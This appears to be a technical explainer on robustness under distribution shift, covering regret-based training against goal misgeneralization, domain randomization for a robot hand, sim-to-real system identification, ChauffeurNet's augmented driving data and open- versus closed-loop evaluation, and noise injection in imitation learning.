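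Suppose the coin is at the end in 99% of training levels and somewhere else in 1%. Collecting it scores 1 and missing it scores 0. Assume that both policies cross every level safely and that the one that runs to the end never collects a moved coin by chance. The last column shows results when 90% of deployment levels have a moved coin.

| Policy | Training score | Largest regret | Deployment score |
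|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Runs to the end | 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 |

If ordinary training stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it can accept either policy, even though their deployment scores differ by 0.90. If training instead keeps the largest regret to 0.01 or less, the policy must score at least 0.99 on every level, including those with a moved coin, which rules out a policy that runs to the end.

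### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends mainly on whether developers can build levels that distinguish the goals and reward the agent correctly on them. Both are easy in CoinRun, because a program can put the coin anywhere and the game records whether the character touches it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using simulators and learned world models to create a wide range of situations elsewhere. If none of the available levels distinguishes the goals, developers cannot use regret to tell them apart.

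Correct rewards may be harder to provide, because developers are most likely to overlook unusual situations when they write the reward. If the game had rewarded the character for touching the end wall, an agent that ran past a moved coin would have had no regret, so the method would not have corrected it.

The theorem also requires a finite set of levels and an agent that can see everything relevant about its level. If the agent sees only part of this, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

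Raising the lowest score on any level would be a simpler method, but training on a level where the coin is walled off teaches the policy nothing, because every policy scores zero. Regret on such a level is also zero, so a search for high regret skips it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that maximizing the worst-case score can permit goal misgeneralization when some levels have a low best possible score.

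### Random sampling against an adversary

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid games. In one, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, but in distinguishing levels it was separate from the dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

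Ordinary training drew levels at random from this fixed mix. Regret-based training added an adversary, a program that selected levels where it estimated that the agent's regret was high. One version of the adversary stored these levels and replayed them. A more advanced version also edited them slightly to create similar ones.

With fixed random sampling, agents in the corner and keys games pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to teach agents the intended goal. All the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization at 1% in the corner game, and some did so at lower shares. The adversary selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the original mix, so the agent had more chances to learn from them.

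The adversary's success depended on finding distinguishing levels. When these were very rare, the replay method seldom found one to keep, and its agents pursued the proxy. The edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a separate test, edits could do this, for example by moving the cheese, and the method sometimes prevented misgeneralization even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

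Regret was also hard to estimate, because the best possible score on a level is usually unknown. The practical estimate substituted the agent's best score so far on that level. Suppose an agent could score 1 on a level but has never scored more than 0.4, its current average. Its true regret is 0.6, but the estimate is zero, which gives the adversary no reason to select the level.

This error mattered most in the keys game, where distinguishing levels had few chests and the agent rarely scored high by chance. With the practical estimate, the editing adversary did worse than fixed random sampling. The researchers also calculated the best possible score exactly, using an algorithm of a kind that isn't available for most real tasks. With the exact score, the same adversary prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

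In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also found that existing estimates miss challenging levels. They propose an estimate that identifies such levels better, and a level generator that receives feedback more often while it builds each level. Together these consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance on new levels in general, so the results do not show whether the new estimate would also expose more proxy goals.

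## A robot hand trained only in simulation

CoinRun's training and test levels came from the same program, but a robot trained in a simulator has to work in the real world. Developers use simulators because reinforcement learning takes more practice than a physical robot can safely get. The simulated friction, weights and camera images never quite match the real ones, a mismatch that roboticists call the reality gap, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. In domain randomization, developers randomly change the simulator's physical and visual settings for each episode so that a policy cannot rely on any one version of them. The best-known example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's cube.

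### Reality as one more variation

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) suggested that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to a model like "just another variation". The researchers trained a network to locate small objects on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, they randomly changed the surface textures, the lights, the camera angle, and the number and positions of the objects. The textures were plain colors, gradients and checkerboards, with no attempt at realism. The network's error averaged about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

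Some kinds of variety mattered much more than others. Accuracy fell sharply when the training images used fewer than 1,000 textures. When Tobin and colleagues left irrelevant objects out of the images, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random pixel noise made almost no difference.

The same idea applies to physics. Let ξ be one complete draw of the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass and motor strength, and let V(π, ξ) be the total reward that policy π can expect under those settings. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest

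average return = average over random ξ of V(π, ξ)

The table gives made-up returns for three policies at three equally likely levels of friction, where 10 is the best possible.

| Policy | Slippery | Medium | Sticky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized for medium friction | 0 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Cautious everywhere | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tests the friction, then adapts | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without the third policy, training would choose the cautious policy, even if the real robot has medium friction and would do better with the specialist. The third policy avoids most of this loss in performance, but it needs a memory of the result of its friction test.

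### Widening the ranges automatically

Someone has to decide how much each setting may vary. In an earlier project, OpenAI trained the same type of hand to turn a block to requested orientations, and spent months adjusting the ranges manually. The resulting policy averaged 18.8 successful turns in a row. When Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, it averaged 4.0, presumably because both the robot and the simulator had changed.

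They replaced the manual work with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which works as follows:

1. Begin with a single version of the simulator, based on measurements of the real hand. Every range has zero width.
2. In about half of the runs, pick one setting, fix it at the upper or lower end of its range, and draw the others at random. Count the goals the policy reaches before it drops the object, runs out of time or reaches 50.
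3. After 240 runs at one end of a range, average the counts. If the average is 20 or more, move that end outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise, leave it alone.
4. In the remaining runs, draw every setting at random from its range. Train the policy on all the runs, and repeat.

Suppose a range runs from 0.9 to 1.1. If the policy averages 23 successes at 1.1, ADR raises the upper end to 1.12, and if it averages 8, ADR lowers it to 1.08. Testing the ends deliberately matters because random draws seldom land there, just as random sampling seldom found the revealing levels in CoinRun. But ADR tests only one extreme at a time, so a policy may still fail when several settings are extreme at once.

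Starting with narrow ranges also made training faster. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed ranges, those given wider ranges took longer to learn. This fits the earlier finding that noise-free training can work better than noisy training.

The simulator omitted some physical effects, so the team added simple models of delayed commands and of backlash, the slack in a motor's gears. They also applied random forces, generated by a small neural network whose weights they redrew at random for each episode. In simulated tests this worked better than training an adversary to choose the forces, which they attribute to the greater variety of the random forces.

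### How memory lets the hand adapt

The hand's policy includes a recurrent network, whose memory carries information from one time step to the next. This memory keeps changing as the hand moves, even though the network's weights are fixed after training. Akkaya and colleagues looked for signs that the policy used this memory to infer the physics of its surroundings.

In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy flipped the cube over repeatedly. Later flips took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first, and failures were most common early on. Erasing the memory after the tenth flip temporarily slowed the policy. Changing the physics without erasing the memory also slowed it, and caused more failures than erasing the memory did, probably because the policy was still acting as if the old physics applied. When the researchers disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually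 declined, though the policy never did as well as with a working hand.

The researchers also trained a small second network to predict, from the contents of the memory, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was at chance at the start of a trial but exceeded 80% within seconds. Predictions of the cube's mass were only 50–60% accurate, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces. For policies trained on the block task, size predictions after 4.8 seconds were 68% accurate with the narrowest ranges and 83% accurate with much wider ones. Wider ranges were therefore associated with better identification of the physics, as well as more tolerance of variation in it, but the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

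### Solving the cube

Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy controlled the fingers. The hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The test sequence had 43 steps, with 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, and each policy had ten attempts. In most tests, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

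| Training | Face angles from | Average steps completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | Sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | Sensors | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate means that two of ten attempts succeeded. Half the sequence required 15 quarter turns, and the full sequence required 26, more than nearly all scrambled cubes need. The first two policies had equal training time and computing power, so comparing them isolates the effect of ADR. The later policies trained for months on more computers, and training for the cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in all, so their improvement cannot be attributed entirely to wider ranges.

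Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. Training had included none of these disturbances, yet the hand still turned and flipped the cube several times under each one. The team did not measure success rates, so the tests don't show how reliably it could do this.

### How well simulated scores predicted real ones

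Akkaya and colleagues report cube results only for the real hand, so the best evidence comes from the simpler block task. The table gives the average number of successful turns in a row, capped at 50, over 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones. The ADR policies are ordered by how wide their randomization ranges had become.

| Training ranges | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
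| ADR, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Among the ADR policies, those that scored higher in simulation always scored higher on the real hand. The policy with hand-set ranges, however, beat the "large" ADR policy in simulation but achieved only a fifth as many real successes after the same amount of training. The simulated test drew its settings from the hand-set ranges, so it repeated that policy's training conditions, whereas the ADR policies had never trained on that particular mix. The same problem arose when image classifiers were tested on corruptions they had trained on.

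The simulated scores were poor forecasts of the real ones. Even the best policy achieved only 32.0 successes on the real hand, compared with 46.7 in simulation. This gap of 14.7 was still much smaller than the 39.8 with manually set ranges, mostly because the policy did better on the real hand.

For the vision network that tracked the cube, a lower error in simulation did not always mean a lower error on real images. Without randomization, the network's average orientation error was 3.95° in simulation and 128.83° on real images. With hand-set randomization, the errors were 6.52° and 7.81°. A developer who chose the network with the lower simulated error would have picked one that was useless on the robot. As ADR widened the ranges of visual randomization, the simulated error rose from 5.02° to 15.76°, while the real error fell from 8.93° to 7.48°. The simulated images had become harder,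 so the simulated scores from different stages were not comparable.

Even with randomization, training also needed an accurate simulator. After Akkaya and colleagues improved their model of the hand's tendons and matched the simulated joint movements to recordings of the real hand, the average number of turns on a simplified cube, measured over ten real trials, rose from 4.8 to 14.3.

### When randomization provably works

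Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, studied when a policy trained this way comes close to the best possible policy for the real robot. They define the sim-to-real gap as

gap(π) = best possible real return − real return of π

This differs from the generalization gap, because it compares two policies in the real world instead of one policy in two places.

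The theory assumes that the real robot behaves exactly like one of the simulator's versions. Suppose there are M equally likely versions, and some policy exists that loses at most C in each of them, compared with the best policy for that version. Training finds the policy with the highest average return, so its average loss is at most C too. By the same reasoning as in the coverage bound for foggy road signs,

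loss in reality ≤ M × C

With 10 versions and C = 2, the real loss is at most 20. When settings vary continuously, Chen and colleagues replace M with 1/ν, where ν is the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system, and add a small term for the remaining difference between the two. Making the ranges wider than necessary lowers ν and weakens the guarantee.

For C to be small, the policy must have a memory, so that it can adapt to the version it is in. It must also be able to recover from mistakes, which means it can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps. With a finite number of versions, the total loss over H steps then grows no faster than √H, apart from a logarithmic factor. Running the robot four times as long roughly doubles the limit on the total loss, and so roughly halves the limit on the loss per step. If mistakes can be permanent, the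 total loss may instead grow in proportion to H. The robot hand cannot always recover from mistakes, because it cannot pick up a cube it has dropped.

The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy on average, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. A more basic problem is that real robots bend, wear out and have slack in their gears. If the simulator cannot reproduce one of these effects, no choice of ranges will include the real robot.

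### Measuring the robot instead

Developers can also narrow the reality gap through system identification, which means recording the real robot's movements and adjusting the simulator until it reproduces them. This takes time on the robot, but the resulting policy can be less cautious because it isn't trained for conditions the robot will never meet. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) found that randomizing physics did not make a four-legged robot's policies more robust in most simulated tests, except when delays were randomized.

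Recent work on legged robots has made a stronger case for measurement. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hung robots in the air and recorded their legs moving for 20 to 60 seconds. They fitted about 49 parameters, such as joint friction and command delay, then trained walking policies without randomizing the robot's own dynamics. They still varied the terrain and ground friction and pushed the robot at random. The method worked on three main robots and at least ten others. On a four-legged robot called ANYmal, it cut the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance by 32% compared with an earlier method that used a learned model of the motors. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, chose movements that would reveal the most about a robot's physics.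 Their policies outperformed the comparison methods by 42–63% on tasks such as precise jumping. Neither result shows exactly how much better measurement is than randomizing over well-chosen wide ranges.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, made that comparison directly, but on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for reality. Scores were negative, and values nearer zero were better. Training on the initial guess scored −771, and ten measurement runs improved this to −344. Randomizing over wide ranges that included the true values, without measuring, scored −749. Once they had any measurements, adding randomization around the estimate never helped. The pendulum was an easy case for measurement because the simulator could match "reality" exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more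 useful when the simulator cannot do so.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on a 19 kg two-legged robot with either a 15 kg load or a slippery floor. The table gives success rates in a second simulator that the policies had not trained in.

| Method | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
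| Wide randomization, adapting to recent motion | 70% | 95% |
| Measured load and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model of the robot's motion | 97% | 99% |

Both conditions fell outside the narrow ranges but inside the wide ones. The policy trained on the wide ranges stayed stable by crouching and walking on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure because they wanted upright walking. Inferring the physics from recent motion largely fixed this, as the theory's emphasis on memory would suggest. Measurement worked for the load but failed on the slippery floor, where the fitting procedure estimated the friction at 0.89 instead of 0.25.

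In the last method, Dai and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the robot's next state, adjusted it with about 30 minutes of data from the new conditions, and continued training the policy with the network as the simulator. This method does not require developers to choose which physical quantities to measure. On the real robot, the adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface. The policy with narrow randomization failed every trial. Dai and colleagues did not test the other methods on the real robot.

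Developers often combine measurement with randomization. For a robot hand, *AdaDexTrack* (2026) describes measuring the stiffness and damping of the joints, then randomizing the hand slightly and the objects over a wide range. Most of the variation is therefore in what the developers know least about. Developers also still use wide randomization for legged robots. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varies mass, friction, gravity and motor strength during training, delays terrain readings by up to 60 milliseconds, and pushes the robot at random.

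Choosing what to randomize can matter as much as choosing the ranges. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), withholding commands from random joints during training improved transfer to real hands more than any other step tested. This imitated motors that responded late or missed a command, the main causes of failure on the real hardware.

*DexSim2Real* (2026) sets randomization ranges using feedback from a model that interprets images and text. Across six tasks for robot hands, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 28.5 percentage points with ordinary randomization, 19.2 with ADR and 8.3 with the new method. Replacing the new method with ordinary randomization lowered real success by 12.4 points, which is less than the 20.2-point difference between their gaps. If both figures describe the same models, the new method narrowed the gap partly because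 its success rate in simulation was lower.

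## ChauffeurNet: a driving model trained on synthetic mistakes

Self-driving cars can be trained by imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recordings of human drivers, rather than by trial and error in a simulator, as the robot hand was. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo trained a model on about 60 days of driving and found that copying alone produced a poor driver. They improved it by adding altered examples, randomly removing inputs and losses, and training it on extra prediction tasks.

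The ChauffeurNet models were also tested in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, a model predicts what a recorded driver did next, and its predictions don't control the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, usually in a simulator. The simplest model did better than the full one in the open-loop test but drove far worse in the closed-loop test.

### Why 60 days of good driving were not enough

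ChauffeurNet takes as input a map of an area 80 metres square, seen from above, rather than camera images. A separate perception system locates the road, the traffic lights and other road users, and software draws them on the map. The map also shows the speed limits, the planned route and the car's positions over the last 8 seconds. The network uses this map to predict ten positions for the car over the next 2 seconds, and control software converts the predicted path into steering and braking.

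Bansal and colleagues had about 26 million training examples. A model trained only to copy them could follow lanes and stop at signs and red lights. But on a narrow street with a parked car, it would get stuck or hit the car even though there was room to steer around it.

The recorded drivers were nearly always close to the middle of their lane. When the model drives, a small error moves the car away from where a human driver would be. The next prediction starts from a less familiar position, so it is likely to be worse, and the errors accumulate. Under the coverage bound, a low training error guarantees nothing about positions the recorded drivers never reached. More recordings of the same kind add few examples of recovery, because good drivers rarely need to recover.

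### Pushing the car off its path

Bansal and colleagues therefore made artificial examples of recovery:

1. Take a recorded path and keep its start and end fixed.
2. Move the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turn it by up to 60 degrees either way.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the start, the new midpoint and the end. Discard the curve if it bends too sharply to be practical.
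4. Train the model to predict the part of the curve that leads from the displaced midpoint back to the original path.

These examples had a tenth of the normal weight in training, so that the model would not learn to swerve. Unlike darkening a photograph, this augmentation changes the correct answer, because a displaced car needs a new path. The researchers had to assume that a smooth return was the right response. They deliberately kept the curves that ran into other cars or off the road.

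Moving a car on a drawn map is easy, but a planner that uses cameras also needs new images of the road from the displaced position. *RAP* (2025) describes producing these images by redrawing recorded scenes in simplified 3D, and *SimScale* (2025) describes generating camera video in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the displaced car.

### Hiding the car's recent movements

The model could use the car's past positions as a shortcut. A human driver slows down before a stop sign, so a model can predict the stop from the slowing alone. When the model drives, the car does not slow down unless the model makes it, so the car may never stop. Bansal and colleagues removed all past positions except the current one from half of the training examples, which forced the model to use other information, such as the sign.

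*ChauffeurNet* compared five models, all trained with past positions randomly hidden, so its experiments do not show how much this helped. *CarPlanner* (2025) reports that randomly hiding past positions and speed improved closed-loop driving for a planner trained by imitation. It made driving worse for a planner trained by reinforcement learning, because it interfered with estimates of how good each action was.

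### Penalties for crashing and leaving the road

For each future step, ChauffeurNet also predicts B(x, y), the probability that the car will cover each pixel of the map. Let O(x, y) be 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. With 160,000 pixels,

collision loss = (1/160,000) Σ B(x, y) × O(x, y)

If the predicted car overlaps a parked one on two pixels, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the sum is 1.5. The sum falls to zero if the model moves its prediction clear of the parked car. Two similar losses penalize any part of the predicted car that is off the road or outside a car-wide strip along the target path.

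Because the recorded drivers did not crash, a model that copied them closely would soon have almost no collision loss left to learn from. The shifted paths that run into other cars solve this problem but create another, because the imitation loss rewards the model for copying those crashes. Bansal and colleagues therefore switched off the imitation loss at random:

total loss = w × imitation losses + environment losses

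Here w is 0 or 1 with equal probability for each example. ChauffeurNet compares this with a model trained with w fixed at 0.5. The average weight is the same, but when w is random, half of the examples don't train the model to copy the driver.

The environment losses include the three penalties and the losses for two auxiliary tasks. One task is to predict where other road users will go, and the other is to predict which parts of the map are road. Both tasks use the same intermediate features as the driving task, as in the multi-task vision networks.

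### Five models in simulated traffic

Bansal and colleagues tested five models in closed loop. In one set of 20 scenarios, the car started off-center and at an angle in its lane, just before a curve. In another, it approached a parked car at one of five speeds in one of four places.

| Training | Recovered from displaced start | Hit parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0% | About half |
| Copying, shifted paths | 50% | About half |
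| Copying, shifted paths, environment losses | 50% | About half |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | 100% | About half |
| The same, with imitation removed at random (full model) | 100% | 10% |

The displaced starts resembled the shifted paths used in training, so the displaced-start test has the same weakness as testing an image classifier on corruptions it has trained on. The parked-car test is better evidence of a general improvement. Shifted paths alone did not noticeably reduce collisions there, and the environment losses did so only when the researchers also removed the imitation loss at random. The full model's 10% collision rate is two collisions in 20 attempts, and at the highest speeds there was too little time to steer around the parked car.

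The third set of 20 scenarios had a slower car ahead on a straight road. Some models stopped and stayed there, and most hit the other car when the difference in speed was greatest. In those cases, the model with imitation at half weight did better than the full model. The full model twice tried to pass the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road.

The experiments do not isolate the benefit of the auxiliary tasks, because Bansal and colleagues added them at the same time as the three penalties. To check whether the full model was responding to the right cues, they tested it in 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign and 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly in both sets. It also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but they report no success rate and judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

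### Better predictions and worse driving

For the open-loop test, Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and actual positions on 10,000 recorded examples. The copying model had smaller errors than the full model. A developer choosing between them by this score would have picked the copying model, which hit the parked car about half the time and never recovered from a displaced start.

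This reversal came partly from the choice of test examples. The copying model had trained only to predict recorded paths, which is exactly what the test measured. The full model had lost some accuracy on recorded paths but had learned to recover and avoid collisions, which ordinary recordings hardly test. When the researchers displaced the cars in the test examples, the copying model made larger errors than the model that had also trained on shifted paths.

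Average error also doesn't measure how errors combine over time. Suppose two models each choose a heading that is wrong by 1 degree at every moment, in a car travelling at 10 metres per second. If one always errs to the left and nothing corrects it, its car drifts sideways by 0.17 metres per second and is 0.87 metres off course after 5 seconds. If the other alternates between left and right, its car stays close to the lane centre. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that recorded tests can also penalize good driving, because a safe path that differs from the recorded one counts as an error.

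*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found a similar problem in 45 models that steered a simulated car. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error and successful trips had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It rose to 0.54 when the test data included steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when the data also included views from cameras pointing to either side. Of two models with similar errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

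### Recorded tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent work confirms that prediction error is a weak guide to driving performance. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 model variants on longer simulated routes. Two error measures that had correlations of about 0.65 in the 2018 study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score that counts both distance completed and infractions.

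Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain produced a correlation of 0.69. Uncertainty was estimated by running each input through the model several times with dropout and measuring how much the outputs varied. Using several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. In tests with small real vehicles, the weighted measure did best on short routes, but on longer outdoor routes the unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

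Many developers now use NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks whether a 4-second plan is safe instead of how closely it matches the human driver's path. Its original score is

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part runs from 0 to 1. A plan with 0.8 for progress and 1 on every other part scores 11/12, or 0.92. A plan that leaves the road scores 0. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with closed-loop results for eight planners and found a correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings. The correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop results had a strength of only 0.36 across seven planners, which could easily be due to chance.

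One planner ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, although it had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the closed-loop scores they used come from a protocol that reports slow driving separately. Still, progress scores predicted closed-loop results much better than collision-avoidance scores did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. *iPad* (2025) reports a stronger version of this pattern. Across 20 saved checkpoints of one planner, better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving. Part of the reason may be that recorded traffic does not react to the planner's car.

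*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a later Waymo study by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. The researchers trained models on 447,000 hours of driving, about 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet had. As they increased the computing power used for training, the open-loop error and the number of closed-loop failures fell along similar curves. But their models shared one design and one training objective, and the researchers had adjusted how assertively each one drove before comparing them. ChauffeurNet's five models had different training losses, and the one with the best open-loop score was not the best in closed-loop driving.

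A model can also score well overall and still fail at a basic task. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on 269 turns in three simulators built from recordings of real roads. Four models planned 86–95% of turns correctly on NAVSIM, but in closed loop they completed only 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction made three models fail about a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise completed, but moving it sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect.

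The second version of NAVSIM includes some displaced positions. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes the method, reports a strong correlation with closed-loop scores. However, Gao and colleagues point out that the extra images come from near the human driver's path, so a model never receives images from where its own plan would have led. Four of their models scored within about three points of each other on this version, but in one simulator, one of them completed 13% of the turns and another completed 54%.

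Closed-loop scores can also mislead. The models in this comparison completed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used, and 36% in the other two. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that a planner without cameras scored 32.2% on one closed-loop benchmark, close to the 36.4% of a planner with cameras. A benchmark with so small a gap between the two is a poor measure of how well a model responds to other traffic. In a different closed-loop test, the planner with cameras was much further ahead, because the planners without cameras could no longer rely on the recorded driver's speed and movement after the first step.

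### Synthetic mistakes and the model's own mistakes

Gao and colleagues also tested whether examples like ChauffeurNet's would fix the failed turns. They started with an open-source model built only for lane keeping. Training it on human driving raised the share of turns it completed in one simulator from 19% to 51%. They then let the model drive in that simulator and, at each position it reached, trained it to steer back towards the human driver's line. This stage also added rules for controlling speed, and the success rate rose to 76%. Over both stages, the success rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47% in two simulators the model had not trained in. Without the examples from its own driving, the final model's success rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

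Next, they pushed the car off its path at junctions and trained the model to return. With this extra training, the model completed 23 of the 27 turns in which they pushed the car, while a model trained for just as long without the new examples completed 14. But it did no better on turns without a push in any of the three simulators, and in one its completion rate was 17 percentage points lower.

The model had learned to correct its position partly by following the navigation system's planned route. In one simulator, that route is metres away from the lane at corners. Before the extra training, the model drove 12 turns there cleanly. Afterwards, it managed only 2 of them, but it managed 11 when the researchers supplied an accurate route. Shifting the route at random during training reduced the model's reliance on it, but the resulting models did not complete statistically significantly more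 turns than the comparison model trained for equally long.

An earlier simulator experiment also found a large benefit from training on a model's own mistakes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*Learning by cheating*, 2019) trained a camera-based driving model to copy a teacher program that had access to the simulator's exact map. The model completed 16% of routes when it learned only from recorded trips, and 64% when the teacher also supplied actions for situations the model had reached by itself.

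Gao and colleagues' results do not show that ChauffeurNet's shifted paths were useless. Their model had trained on its own mistakes before they added the pushes, whereas Waymo's copying model had no examples of recovery. They also had only one comparison model for the extra training, so they could have missed small benefits.

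## Noise added while an expert demonstrates a task

Waymo's researchers created examples of recovery by editing recordings, so they had to guess how a driver would have steered back. Developers can instead disturb the expert's actions during the demonstration and record a real recovery. Software adds a small random amount to each action before the robot carries it out, and the expert then has to correct the result. The learner trains on the actions the expert intended, without the random part. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version of this method that also chooses what kind of noise to add.

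### A learner that fits every demonstration and still fails

Consider a system whose state is a single number x, which the expert wants to keep at zero. Each step doubles the state and adds the action u:

next x = 2x + u

The expert's action is −1.5x, so the next state is 0.5x, and any deviation halves at every step. If every demonstration starts at zero, the state stays there and the recorded action is always zero. A learner that uses −0.9x also outputs zero there, so it fits the demonstrations perfectly. But its next state is 1.1x, so a disturbance of 0.01 in deployment grows to about 1.17 in 50 steps.

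Any slope fits these demonstrations, but only slopes between −3 and −1 return the state to zero. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and more demonstrations at zero would not resolve it.

Now suppose the software adds 0.1 to the expert's first action. The state moves to 0.1, and the expert's next intended action is −0.15. Dividing that action by the state gives the correct slope, −1.5. The learner with a slope of −0.9 would have predicted −0.09, so its mistake is now visible in the training data.

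The size of the noise determines how visible the mistake is. If the software adds fresh noise with variance s² at every step, the variance of the state settles at 4s²/3, because each step keeps a quarter of the old variance and adds s². A learner with slope k then has an average squared error of

(k + 1.5)² × 4s²/3

An error below s²/3 means that the slope is within 0.5 of the expert's, close enough for the state to return to zero. The developer can be confident of this once the error is below 0.0033 if s = 0.1, or below 0.000033 if s = 0.01.

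### How fast errors can grow

The accumulation of errors that made Waymo's copying model drive badly is called compounding error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, measure the problem by comparing two errors over a task of T steps:

on-expert error = average over demonstrations of Σ (learner's action − expert's action)²

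trajectory error = average over starting states of Σ min{1, (difference in state)² + (difference in action)²}

The on-expert error is an open-loop score. The trajectory error sums the step-by-step differences between the paths the learner and the expert take when each acts from the same starting state. Capping each step's difference at 1 stops a few runaway paths from dominating the average.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the second kind of error can be exponentially larger than the first. They constructed families of control problems in which the expert always recovers from disturbances and a learner can reach a small on-expert error ε. In one family, the system may be unstable without the expert's corrections. For every learning method, that family contains a problem on which

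error along the learner's own path ≥ c × min{2ᵀ × ε, 1}

The error on the left is the extra cost the learner incurs compared with the expert, and c is a constant that does not depend on T. If ε is one in a million, 2ᵀ × ε passes 1 after 20 steps. The result covers methods that use memory or randomness and methods with access to the costs, provided they learn only from the expert's undisturbed demonstrations.

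In Simchowitz and colleagues' other main construction, the error can grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling, even though the systems settle down without any control. This result applies only to policies that respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state.

A variation on the scalar example gives the idea of the proof. Suppose each step either doubles the state or doubles it and reverses its sign, and the learner is not told which. Demonstrations that stay at zero look the same in both cases. A learner with slope k multiplies its deviation by k + 2 in one system and by k − 2 in the other. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 2 or more.

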